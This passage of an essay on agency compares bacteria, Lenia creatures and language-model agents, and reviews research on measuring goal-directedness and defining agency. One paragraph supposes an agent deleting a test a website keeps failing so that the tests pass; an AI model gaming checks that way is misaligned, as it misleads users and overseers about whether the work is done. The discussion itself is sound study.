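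An experimenter could test whether a creature itself responds to those effects by making turning away harmful, for example by putting a deadly obstacle on the side it usually turns toward. Cool and colleagues' creatures would almost certainly keep making the same mistake. Lenia's next state depends only on its present one, so a creature that has fully recovered its shape carries no record of the last encounter except its position and heading. But *E. coli* also keeps swimming toward methyl-aspartate, which it can't use, so this test would exclude some behaviour of living cells too.

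*E. coli* has a separate steering system. *Interactive Models in Synthetic Biology* distinguishes the stability of a whole system from regulation, in which a dedicated subsystem detects a change and adjusts the rest, and it gives the signalling pathway that steers bacteria as an example of regulation. In a Lenia creature, by contrast, the same cells following the same rule hold the body together, move it and turn it. An experimenter could look for a small change to the rule that stops the creature turning without affecting its shape, speed or recovery. If no such change exists, turning is part of how the creature holds together, and nothing in the creature is specifically for steering.

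For the sorting programs, researchers should choose the measure of progress before running the test, and show that the program can't finish without moving backwards by that measure. They could then compare a frozen number that blocks every direct route with one that blocks nothing. A program that can really make detours should backtrack more in the first case. Bubble and insertion sort would fail this test if the measure were the number of pairs in the wrong order, because they never increase it, even when they get stuck.

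## Language-model agents: capable behaviour without self-maintenance

Lenia's rule fits on one line, and the creatures it produces do very little. A large language model can do skilled work, but its behaviour depends on billions of parameters. Engineers can read every one of them but can explain only a small part of what they do together.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, then train it on tasks where better answers get higher scores. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop by a program, with tools and a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a shopping website that charges some customers twice.

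1. The program sends the model the request and a list of available commands, such as opening a file or running a test.
2. The model produces text that includes a command.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The model receives the longer text and produces another command, and so on until it reports that the job is done.

The model's numbers usually stay the same throughout, and only the text grows.

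Language-model agents can now complete long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. In March 2025, the best models could complete tasks of about an hour half the time, and they have since reached the same success rate on tasks of many hours.

### Where the tests disagree

Tests based on behaviour and tests based on self-maintenance both tend to count a bacterium as an agent, but they give opposite answers about language-model agents.

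| Test | *E. coli* | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does a goal predict its behaviour well? | Usually | Usually |
| Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Mostly over many generations | Often within a single task |
| Does it make and repair its own parts? | Yes | No |
| Does it have to keep working to stay in existence? | Yes | No |

The second row is Kenton and colleagues' causal definition. A language-model agent fits this definition better than a simple thermostat does, because when a command stops working, the agent can read the error message and try a different one.

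The last two rows concern closure of constraints, in which a system's parts produce and repair one another. A language-model agent depends on factories to make its chips and a company to pay for its electricity. If the company switches it off, the model doesn't decay as a starving cell does, and someone can restart it a year later from the same file. Anyone who requires closure for agency has to accept that a bacterium is an agent but a system that can do a day's skilled work is not. Defining agency by behaviour instead requires an explanation of whose goals the system is pursuing.

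### The physiologist and the field biologist

*Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) describes the two approaches behind this disagreement. Researchers who take the architectural approach start with systems that everyone accepts as agents, study how these are organised, and look for the same organisation elsewhere. Some require a capacity for reasoning, others central control of the body, and others life or something like it. Researchers who take the behavioural approach ask whether a system behaves as if it were acting, or whether they need to attribute beliefs and desires to make sense of it.

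Wong's main objection to the architectural approach is that it is chauvinistic. If all the accepted agents are alive, life will look necessary for agency, even if it is only a feature those examples share. To exclude a different architecture fairly, we need a reason why it can't support agency.

Behavioural tests can over-attribute agency, as Heider and Simmel's film suggests. They can also be chauvinistic. A machine passes the Turing test if people can't tell its conversation from a person's, so the test counts against any agent that behaves unlike a human. In an experiment Wong describes, people judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time.

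Wong argues that we need both approaches, because we would withdraw a verdict based on behaviour if we found that nothing in the system could plausibly support it. For example, many people would stop calling a machine an agent if they learned that it looked up each reply in an impossibly large table, even though its conversation had not changed.

Wong finds some support for agency in ChatGPT's architecture, since training by reward seems to give a system goals of its own. But Wong also reports that ChatGPT did poorly on ARC, a set of puzzles that test abstract reasoning, which is one of the specific abilities that people's general abilities rest on. That evidence is out of date, because later models do much better on such puzzles. Wong's other reason for doubt, that we don't understand how the architecture produces the behaviour, is still a good one.

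### Rules that change themselves

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes an architectural test defined without reference to brains or life. The test sorts systems by how they turn an input I into an output R, with ε standing for random noise.

- **Class I** systems only scale the input: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t). The factor α can drift over time, but not because of the input.
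- **Class II** systems transform the input by a fixed rule T, which can include a memory of past inputs: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
- **Class III** systems have a rule that changes with their own outputs: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

Being in Class III is supposed to be necessary for agency but not sufficient.

Brett Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each class. For Class I they used a thermostatic switch. For Class II they used a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. For Class III they added a slow mechanism that adjusts the memristor's sensitivity based on its recent activity, as living receptors do.

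They then fed each device a regular wave and plotted output against input. The switch produced points on two straight lines, which indicates no memory. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, because its output depended on the recent past as well as the present. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted. When they sped up the wave from one cycle every ten seconds to ten cycles a second, the adaptive memristor's sensitivity rose, while the ordinary memristor's settled at a constant value.

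The measurements distinguish these three devices, but the simulated switch is a poor model of a thermostat because it changes state on a fixed timetable, regardless of its input. A household thermostat that switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C has a simple memory, since at 20 °C its output depends on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. Its plot would form a loop, so it should be in Class II. Kagan and colleagues put "on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although both names usually describe the same device.

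Whether a system belongs in Class II or Class III also depends on how we describe it. If we count the changing rule Tₜ as part of the system's memory, the whole system follows the fixed rule G and belongs in Class II. The same choice affects how we classify language-model agents, which Kagan and colleagues did not test. If we treat the growing text as the system's memory, the model's weights are a fixed rule and the system can't be an agent. If we instead treat the text as setting the rule for handling the next result, each output changes that rule and the system belongs in Class III.

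The condition is also easy to meet. Kagan and colleagues say that adaptivity can count as "a minimal expression of agency", which would make the adaptive memristor, an electrical component with adjustable sensitivity, a minimal agent. Their condition is therefore safer for ruling systems out than for classifying them as agents.

### Trying hard at a task

Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness in language models themselves. Xu and Rivera made an early attempt in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). They reasoned that a far-sighted system should be able to pursue rare rewards. They trained copies of a small model, Llama-2-7B, on maths problems, scoring some copies on every piece of each answer and others on one random piece. A second program learned to tell the two kinds apart by their internal activity, even when the copies had trained on different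 problems. But the program only recognised how the copies had been trained, and it is an assumption that those with rarer scores were more goal-directed.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. They defined goal-directedness as the share of its ability that a model uses:

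GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement had an error of about 10%, so a careful model would measure each block several times. Towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres. Suppose a model could average 17.4 centimetres by measuring as well as it can, but actually averages 16.8. It gains 1.8 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 2.4, so its score is 1.8/2.4 = 0.75.

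Everitt and colleagues estimated how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated choosing two blocks using height estimates with errors of the same size. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, all now well behind the best models.

Most of the models did not use their full abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then continued without doing so. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level it was capable of. The models' ranking was similar across four tasks, which suggests that the score partly reflects the model and not just the task.

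A low score is hard to interpret because Everitt and colleagues assessed only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early might be only weakly directed at building the tower, or it might be strongly directed at finishing quickly, which its training could have rewarded. A high score doesn't show agency, since a simple thermostat always uses all the ability it has and would presumably score 1.

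### Maps and plans inside a model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model text maps of square grids with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

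The model made the best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. In another version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from human writing that keys matter in games.

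They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true locations, but it recovered the walls poorly. They trained another probe to predict the model's upcoming moves. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

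These maps could explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. This is the kind of internal evidence that Okasha wanted. Overall, though, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did (87% against 83%). The researchers attribute this to having to pick a single square for the goal when the model's own map is blurred. Allowing several candidate squares improved the match, but it would do so for almost any behaviour, because more moves then count as right.

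It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once and at certain points in the text. Replacing the activity in one layer, at the points where the probes had read it, had no effect. For reasons like this, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal evidence of beliefs and desires is too fragile to rely on without behavioural evidence.

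Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the networks' raw weights failed to identify which task each had learned. They take this to show that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to find it. But comparing the weights of separate networks is harder than studying activity within one model, where each part has the same role from one run to the next. The classifier's failure therefore does not mean that Arghal and colleagues' method must fail.

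Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to behavioural tests are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just something yellow. If every path leads to the same black hole, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at reaching it as a mouse that wants to be there. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a researcher's model fits a system. That is true, but the researcher doesn't decide how good the fit is. "It wants to reach the goal square" predicts the moves of Arghal and colleagues' agent much better than "it wants to reach the top left corner".

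### Whose goal is it?

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that on Davidson's and Dennett's interpretationist views, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make sense in light of them. The agent repairing the website is a good candidate for having both. Nobody can predict its next command by calculating with billions of numbers, but a programmer can often predict it by asking what would help find the fault. People predicted chess computers' moves in the same way in 1971, although a chess computer had only one goal, which everyone knew.

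*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why goals are harder to attribute to a language model than to an animal. We can usually assume that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. Suppose an agent working on a website deletes a test that the site keeps failing. It might want to pass every test and believe that deleting one counts, or it might want to help the user and believe that the test was faulty.

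Economists have tried to infer models' preferences from their choices. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money with another player. Most preferred an equal split, and they appeared to dislike inequality more than people typically do in similar experiments. But when the researchers reworded the task to hide its social setting, the models moved towards maximising their own payoff. Rewording can change people's choices too, but a preference that depends this much on wording is weak evidence of a lasting goal.

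One explanation is that the model is playing a role. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares a model after the first stage of training to an author. To continue a story about a man choosing between helping a friend and protecting his ambitions, the model has to represent what the man wants, but it need not want the same thing. On this view, the assistant a user talks to is another character. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* favours a similar suggestion by Shanahan and colleagues, that we treat a model's conversation as role-play rather than the expression of an inner self.

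Role-play explains what a language-model agent says better than what it does. An actor who plays a thief on stage doesn't want the jewels. But if he stays in character in the street and takes a real purse, going round a locked gate to reach it, his behaviour is organised around getting the purse. Similarly, an agent with tools can keep working on the website until the fault is gone, whether or not we call it a character. The comparison does make it harder to say what has the goal. A new prompt can replace one character with another without changing the model's weights, so the goal seems to belong more to the running loop than to the model.

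Another possibility is that the goal belongs to the user. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy. They say that current agents form subgoals and plans, but that people mostly set the final goals, as a passenger does for a driverless car. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "agentic tool" for such a system, which can work by itself but has objectives grounded in human design and use.

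The caretaker who heats a building for her employer also pursues an outside goal, but she has her own reasons to comply. A language model's closest equivalent is a tendency to comply that its training produced. We could say that this tendency is the model's own, just as a bacterium's tendency to swim toward aspartate is its own even though natural selection produced it. Defenders of self-maintenance can answer that aspartate also feeds the bacterium, whereas repairing a website doesn't help keep the model in existence.

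### Does human writing make projection more likely?

Language models give the deflationist a new argument that doesn't apply to bacteria. A model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who wanted things and said so, so the deflationist can argue that what it says about its own wants should be discounted as evidence of agency.

Macrine (2026) argues in *The Embodied Hijack* that throughout human evolution, fluent conversation came only from bodies that had to keep themselves alive. People could therefore safely infer an agent from fluent speech, and they still do so with chatbots, even when they know the inference is wrong. Macrine predicts that the impression of an agent will depend on how fully a system reproduces the signs of a living speaker, regardless of what people believe about the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls this impression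 "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

The objection that agency is projection is stronger when applied to what models say. Suppose that a model with a goal would write "I really want to get this right" in 60% of conversations, and that a model without one would write it in 55%, because people often write such things. Reading the sentence should then multiply our odds that the model has a goal by only 60/55, or about 1.09.

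Some philosophers doubt that a sentence like "I really want to get this right" is the model's own statement. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from human text, as a photocopy does. They also raise a problem for this idea: models can refer to new things. For example, an agent might find an unknown fault in a program and name it "the Tuesday bug", a name no human writer has used for that fault. One could explain this by crediting the agent with an intention to refer to the fault. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that literal meaning requires. If they are right, "I really want to get this right" doesn't literally state a desire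 when a model produces it.

The argument is much weaker for what agents do. Whether the website stops charging customers twice doesn't depend on who is watching or what the agent wrote along the way. We can also predict which files the agent will open by assuming it is trying to fix the double charge, whereas assuming that the random chevrons are chasing the cursor predicts nothing about them. On this evidence, a language-model agent's agency is no more a projection than a bacterium's.

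Training on human writing does make it more likely that a model's goals are borrowed. The text is full of people pursuing goals, and a model that continues it may pursue the same goals without having any of its own. The model that went to the useless key may have done this. But *E. coli* also swims toward methyl-aspartate because of a tendency it inherited. Its trips are mistakes because they don't serve the bacterium's needs, whereas the model's trip to the key is a mistake only because it doesn't serve what the prompt asked for.

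Researchers could test how much of an agent's behaviour comes from human associations by repeating the experiment with the key renamed "blicket", a made-up word. If the model stopped making detours to fetch it, the earlier detours probably came from stories and games in the training text. Researchers could also give the four moves meaningless names and, halfway through, swap what two of them do without telling the model. A model that was only repeating a familiar kind of route should get lost. If the model changed its moves after the swap and still reached the goal, it would be adjusting them to their effects in a situation that human writing hadn't described, though the goal would still have come from the prompt.

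## What a middle position must satisfy

A middle position uses properties of the systems themselves to count some non-human systems as agents and exclude others. Many definitions could do this, and researchers have proposed requirements for choosing among them. Language-model agents do well on behavioural tests but badly on tests of self-maintenance, so anyone who defines agency has to decide which kind of test matters more.

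### Five requirements

| Requirement | Reason for it | A way to fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude some complex systems | A term that applies to all of them distinguishes nothing | Count everything that stays distinct from its surroundings |
| Rest on more than the observed outcome | Luck and outside forces also affect outcomes | Call whatever state a system ends up in its goal |
| Need no human psychology | Otherwise the definition rules out cells and unfamiliar machines in advance | Require beliefs, or choose conditions by what feels like an agent |
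| Locate agency in the system's causal structure | Agents make things happen in the physical world | Never say what physical conditions make something an agent |
| Explain something that we would otherwise miss | A property that explains nothing new is superfluous | Redescribe a mechanism that we already understand |

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* illustrates the second requirement with poker. The best player can lose because of bad cards, so to judge her skill we have to ask how she would have done with other cards.

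The opposite mistake is to credit a system with an outcome it didn't control. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) measures control by how much a system's choice of actions can affect what happens outside it. Suppose a timer at the power company switches a street lamp on and off. If we wrongly treat "on" and "off" as the lamp's choices, it seems to control whether the street is lit, which is one bit of control. If we treat the timer's schedule as part of the lamp's circumstances, the lamp can do only one thing at any moment and has zero bits. The paper's simulations gave the same two scores for a system that followed an outside schedule.

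A definition can avoid mentioning human psychology and still depend on it. Kagan and colleagues, for example, doubt that a thermostat is an agent partly because most people wouldn't want to call it one. Fermín Fulda avoids this by treating biological agency as a theoretical term that need not match the everyday idea. Physicists did the same with "work". Someone who carries a heavy suitcase along a level platform does no work against gravity, and physicists don't regard her tiredness as a counterexample. A theoretical definition of agency could likewise contradict our intuitions about thermostats, but we would then have to justify it by what it explains.

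### Fulda's two demands

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda makes two demands of any scientific account of agency. The first, *causal location*, is to say what physical conditions make something an agent, without using words such as "goal" that already assume agency. Agents cause physical events, and if every physical event has only physical causes, whatever makes them agents must be physical too. The second, *explanatory indispensability*, is to show that goals explain something that causes alone don't. If the physical conditions explained everything agents do, we could drop the concept of agency.

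To meet the second demand, Fulda contrasts two explanations of why a cheetah turns left. Its nerves and muscles explain how it turned, while its goal of catching a gazelle explains why it turned left and not right, since the gazelle had jumped left. If the gazelle had jumped right, the cheetah would have turned right. In general, if the goal had required a different action, the system would have taken that action.

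Fulda then compares two strategies for defining agency. The *constitutive* strategy, which the self-maintenance theories follow, defines an agent by how its parts produce and maintain one another. This meets the first demand and gives a reason to exclude flames and hurricanes. But Fulda argues that it fails the second, because it wrongly equates what a system needs to survive with what its goal requires. A lizard can have the goal of catching a particular insect and still survive if it misses. It may also have several ways of getting food, and one can be the right way in the circumstances even if none is necessary for survival.

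The *dynamical* strategy, which Fulda associates with Denis Walsh, defines agency by behaviour, using three terms. A goal is a state that a system reliably reaches by adjusting its behaviour, a repertoire is the set of things it can do, and an affordance is anything in its situation that helps or hinders it. For example, glucose is food only for an organism that can digest it, even though its chemical structure is the same everywhere. According to Fulda, this strategy captures how goals explain behaviour. But the three terms are defined by one another, and they do not specify what physical conditions make a system an agent.

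Fulda proposes using the strategies in turn, as physicists do with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but physicists can describe how all three flow without mentioning molecules, and then study how the molecules produce that flow. Similarly, biologists could first identify agents by their behaviour and then use closure of constraints to explain how living things produce that behaviour, which would make closure one way to realise agency rather than its definition.

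This proposal has trouble meeting the requirement to exclude some systems. The ball in syrup also meets the counterfactual condition, since it would have gone further left if the bottom of the bowl had been further left. Fulda cites protein folding as evidence of agency within cells, though a folding protein tends to settle into a low-energy shape much as the ball settles at the bottom. He excludes thermostats and guided missiles because designers gave them their goals, but a missile's behaviour alone doesn't reveal where its goals came from. If a missile and a cheetah differ in their origin or organisation, the definition has to include origin or organisation.

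The claim that goals are indispensable also needs checking case by case. Fulda says that a bacterium swimming toward glucose would have used another response from its repertoire if one pathway had failed. This is often untrue of *E. coli*. Mutants whose flagella can't turn clockwise swim in long runs and don't find another way to climb the gradient. Explaining behavior by goals adds most when a system has several ways to reach the same end and uses another when one fails.

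### Eight criteria for a whole that acts

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, ask what would justify saying that an organism as a whole causes its actions. They consider three rival claims: that the environment causes them, that some part of the organism does, and that its smallest physical constituents do. They propose eight criteria intended to answer all three.

| Criterion | What it requires | Rival cause that it is meant to rule out |
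|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and work to stay out of equilibrium with the surroundings | The environment |
| Persistence | A pattern that lasts while its material is replaced | A part |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that begins inside the system | The environment |
| Holistic integration | Parts that continually adjust to one another | A part |
| Low-level indeterminacy | A microscopic state that doesn't fully fix the next one | The smallest constituents |
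| Multiple realisability | Larger patterns whose effects don't depend on their microscopic details | The smallest constituents |
| Historicity | A past, through selection or learning, that gives signals a meaning | The physical state at a single moment |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the whole system | Separate beliefs and desires |

Potter and Mitchell describe their criteria for agency as dimensions on which systems differ by degree. Such criteria can exclude a system only if high scores on some can't make up for a zero on another. Otherwise, a hurricane would rank quite high, because it is active, its parts affect one another, and countless arrangements of molecules could form the same storm. But Potter and Mitchell also call each criterion necessary, so a zero on any of them should disqualify a system. The hurricane then fails because neither selection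 nor learning has given any signal a meaning for it.

The last two criteria therefore account for most of the exclusions. Low-level indeterminacy excludes no physical system, because Potter and Mitchell derive it from quantum physics, which applies to everything.

If agency requires a history of selection, a bacterium assembled by chance would not qualify as an agent, even if it were identical, molecule for molecule, to one in a pond. It would swim toward food, eat and divide, but food would have no meaning for it because it had no ancestors that benefited from eating. Its descendants could eventually qualify after enough generations of selection, even if they were built in exactly the same way. A defender of the requirement can accept this odd result or say that the bacterium's current needs are enough to make food good for it. The second answer makes history unnecessary, at least for agents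 as simple as bacteria.

### How a matter of degree can have a zero

Speed is a matter of degree, but a parked car has none. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of goal-directedness with a zero of this kind. In their example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is to its left or its right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. The measure is how much better we can predict its moves by assuming that it is after the cheese than by guessing at random. We may assume any level of skill, and we use the level that gives the best predictions. If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability q on either side, its score is

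ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln (1 − q).

| What the mouse does | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Goes to the cheese 60% of the time | 0.02 |
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Always goes right, wherever the cheese is | 0 |
| Avoids the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |

The mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero because assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict what it does. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system also scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. The last row is stranger, since a mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as one that seeks it equally often. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases.

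The zero depends on which goal we test. The mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for the goal of being in the right-hand square. If we can choose any goal after seeing what a system does, almost every regular system with more than one option gets a positive score. A defender could limit the test to goals that come from the system's own organisation, such as keeping itself in repair. A simple thermostat would then score zero, because the room's temperature does nothing to repair it, but so would a salmon swimming upstream to spawn.

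A definition can also combine a threshold with degrees. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements: a standing intent, perception of the situation, a judgement of what is significant in it, selection of actions within constraints, and revision in response to feedback. A system that lacks any of them is not an agent, however capable it is. Above that minimum, agency can be more or less complete. But the paper allows the five elements to be partly present, so the definition still needs to specify how much of each is enough.

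Tsiokos instead separates *agenthood*, which is being a lasting thing with actions available to it, from *agency*, which is the difference those actions make. In one set of simulations, making a system more skilled raised its typical control over its surroundings from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. A system with only one available action has zero agency in this sense, because it controls nothing. But Tsiokos doesn't claim that these systems have goals, and a random switch connected to a powerful motor could also make a large difference to its surroundings.

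Any of these scales may have borderline cases near the bottom. This alone is no reason to reject them, since we can still tell the clear cases apart.

### Relative like velocity, or arbitrary?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues, challenges every definition of this kind. Their frame of reference includes a boundary, a set of causal variables, a test for meaningful goals and a standard for adaptation, and they call all four choices arbitrary.

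Velocity is relative too, but observers can convert it from one frame to another. A passenger walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100 is moving at 105 relative to the ground, and observers in both frames agree on whether she reaches the dining car. The four choices differ in how far they allow similar conversions or facts that observers agree on.

**Boundary.** Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or the surroundings. The two boundaries pick out different systems, so different verdicts about them don't conflict, just as a car can weigh one amount alone and another with its trailer. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may be a special case, and don't rest their argument on it alone.

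**Source of action.** The argument here relies on Kenton and colleagues' result that leaving a variable out of a causal model can change which part looks like the agent. But we have a reason to prefer the fuller model. If it includes a thermometer's blueprint, for example, we can work out from it what a model without the blueprint would show, but we can't do the reverse. Any conclusion we draw from the fuller model is still provisional, because someone may discover another relevant variable, but the same is true of other causal claims.

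Whether a system with a fixed rule is adaptive depends on whether "adaptive" means that its output changes with its input or that its rule changes. Saying which we mean resolves much of the disagreement, but not all of it, because we can often describe the same change either way. For example, we can treat a language-model agent's growing text as input to a fixed rule or as part of a rule that changes.

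Abel and colleagues' argument is strongest when applied to goals. Any behaviour fits some goal, so we need a further principle, such as preferring simple goals, to choose an informative one. No known rule converts the goal chosen by one principle into the goal chosen by another, so the comparison with velocity fails here. But the choice need not be arbitrary, because experiments and facts about a system's internal workings can also count for or against a goal.

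Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame and suggest predictive power as one possible principle. If that or any other principle is defensible, the choice of frame isn't arbitrary. They also leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof of their claim to future work. So far, they have shown that a judgment about agency needs a stated frame, but not that all frames are equally good.

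A property can depend on a frame and still be objective, as a passenger's velocity relative to the ground is. Kagan and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that if agency depends on a frame, it belongs to a perspective and can't be an objective feature of a system.

### Can anyone find a mark of agency?

Some philosophers want a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that all cases of cognition meet and nothing else does. In *Why can't we say what cognition is*, Facchin argues that nobody can currently provide one. He says people want a mark to classify every case correctly, show which approaches to cognition are worth pursuing, and settle which disciplines belong to cognitive science.

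A mark of cognition could describe either the everyday idea or a scientific category. Facchin doubts that there is a single everyday idea. In a Swiss survey, 44% of people thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56% thought they weren't. Psychological research also suggests that people usually classify things by their resemblance to typical examples rather than by strict conditions. Even if people shared one definition, there is little reason to expect it to guide science well, since everyday categories often don't match scientific ones. What we call memory, for instance, turned out to include several different systems.

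The scientific option fails because cognitive science has split into rival traditions, which understand cognition as computation, as the activity of a self-organising system, or as prediction. Each has produced useful results, but their definitions contradict one another. Evidence doesn't easily settle the dispute because the traditions disagree about what counts as evidence. Even researchers who share the framework of active inference disagree about whether cognition is a sophisticated kind of inference that only some organisms perform or a kind of anticipation found in all living things.

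Much of this applies to agency too. Intuitions about thermostats influence definitions of agency, and researchers who study behaviour disagree with those who study self-maintenance about language-model agents. If Facchin is right about cognition, we should not expect one set of conditions to settle every case of agency soon.

A middle position can survive this because it doesn't have to meet Facchin's three demands. It has to include some systems and exclude others for a good reason, and it may leave a grey area between them. Facchin rejects definitions based on clusters of properties partly because they leave grey areas, but that is a defect only in a definition meant to classify every case. A necessary condition that excludes hurricanes can also be useful by itself, even if it doesn't settle whether viruses are agents.

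His point about rival traditions is more troubling, because two middle positions could each give a good reason for their boundary and still disagree about the same machine. One answer is to use separate terms, so that a system could have agency in the behavioural sense but not in the self-maintaining sense. This would remove the contradiction, but there would no longer be a single answer to whether the machine is an agent.

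### Do the parts already do all the work?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument threatens the idea that a system's goals can cause anything. Kim's subject was the mind, but the same reasoning applies to the goals of a cell. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) gives the argument's three premises:

1. **Supervenience.** There can be no difference in a mental state without a difference in the physical state beneath it.
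2. **Causal closure.** Every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. **Exclusion.** An effect that already has a sufficient physical cause doesn't regularly have a separate mental cause as well.

It follows that mental states can cause physical events only if they are physical states. If a white blood cell's chemistry is enough to move it toward a bacterium, a goal separate from that chemistry does not help cause the movement.

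A middle position can reply that to have a goal is to be physically organised in a certain way. The goal then has whatever effects that organisation has, and no separate force is needed.

Potter and Mitchell reply differently, by asking what would have to change for the effect to change. Countless arrangements of air molecules have a temperature of 18 °C, and any of them will make a thermostat set to 20 °C switch on the heater. The heater would still switch on if one arrangement were replaced with another at the same temperature, but not if the air were warm enough. The temperature is therefore a better candidate for the cause than the exact arrangement. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) makes the related argument that large-scale descriptions can add to a causal account without overriding the small-scale one. Kim could still insist that each exact arrangement was sufficient, and the dispute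 would then be about what "cause" means. Even if Potter and Mitchell are right, the air pressure in a hurricane also has causal power by their reasoning, so their reply doesn't help distinguish agents from other large systems.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, want more than this. They cite *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents* as finding that none of the formal theories it analyses meets all of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency. They propose that an agent follows two sets of laws, one for its physical base and one for a higher level.

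They begin by showing how a higher level can fail to matter. Let x be the state of the base, such as the activity of neurons, and let X = b(x) be a higher-level feature that depends entirely on it. Suppose that X appears to influence what the base does next:

x(t+1) = p(x(t), X(t)).

Since X(t) is just b(x(t)), we can substitute it and get

x(t+1) = p(x(t), b(x(t))).

The right-hand side now contains only x, so X has dropped out. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that such a feature is an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the base without affecting it.

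To avoid this, they add a list c that specifies how higher-level features should be related. In a simplified example, a robot holds its left hand 40 centimetres above a table and its right hand 20 centimetres above it. If c specifies "left equals right", there is an error of 20 centimetres and feedback moves the arms. If c specifies "left equals twice right", the error is zero and they stay still. The positions of the arms don't determine which relation is in force, because c changes by a law of its own. If we leave out other inputs, the two laws are

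x(t+1) = p(x(t), error(x(t), c(t))) and c(t+1) = P(c(t)).

Now x can't predict its own future without c. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law P with the "I" that initiates actions.

The algebra is correct, but it works only because Ohmura and colleagues don't count c as part of the base. The robot has to store c somewhere, perhaps in a memory chip, and a brain would have to store it in its neurons or their connections. Let z be the complete physical state, including the arms, the chip and anything else that affects them. If the system is deterministic, then z(t+1) = F(z(t)), and c is a function of z just as X was a function of x. By their own argument, c would then be an epiphenomenon too.

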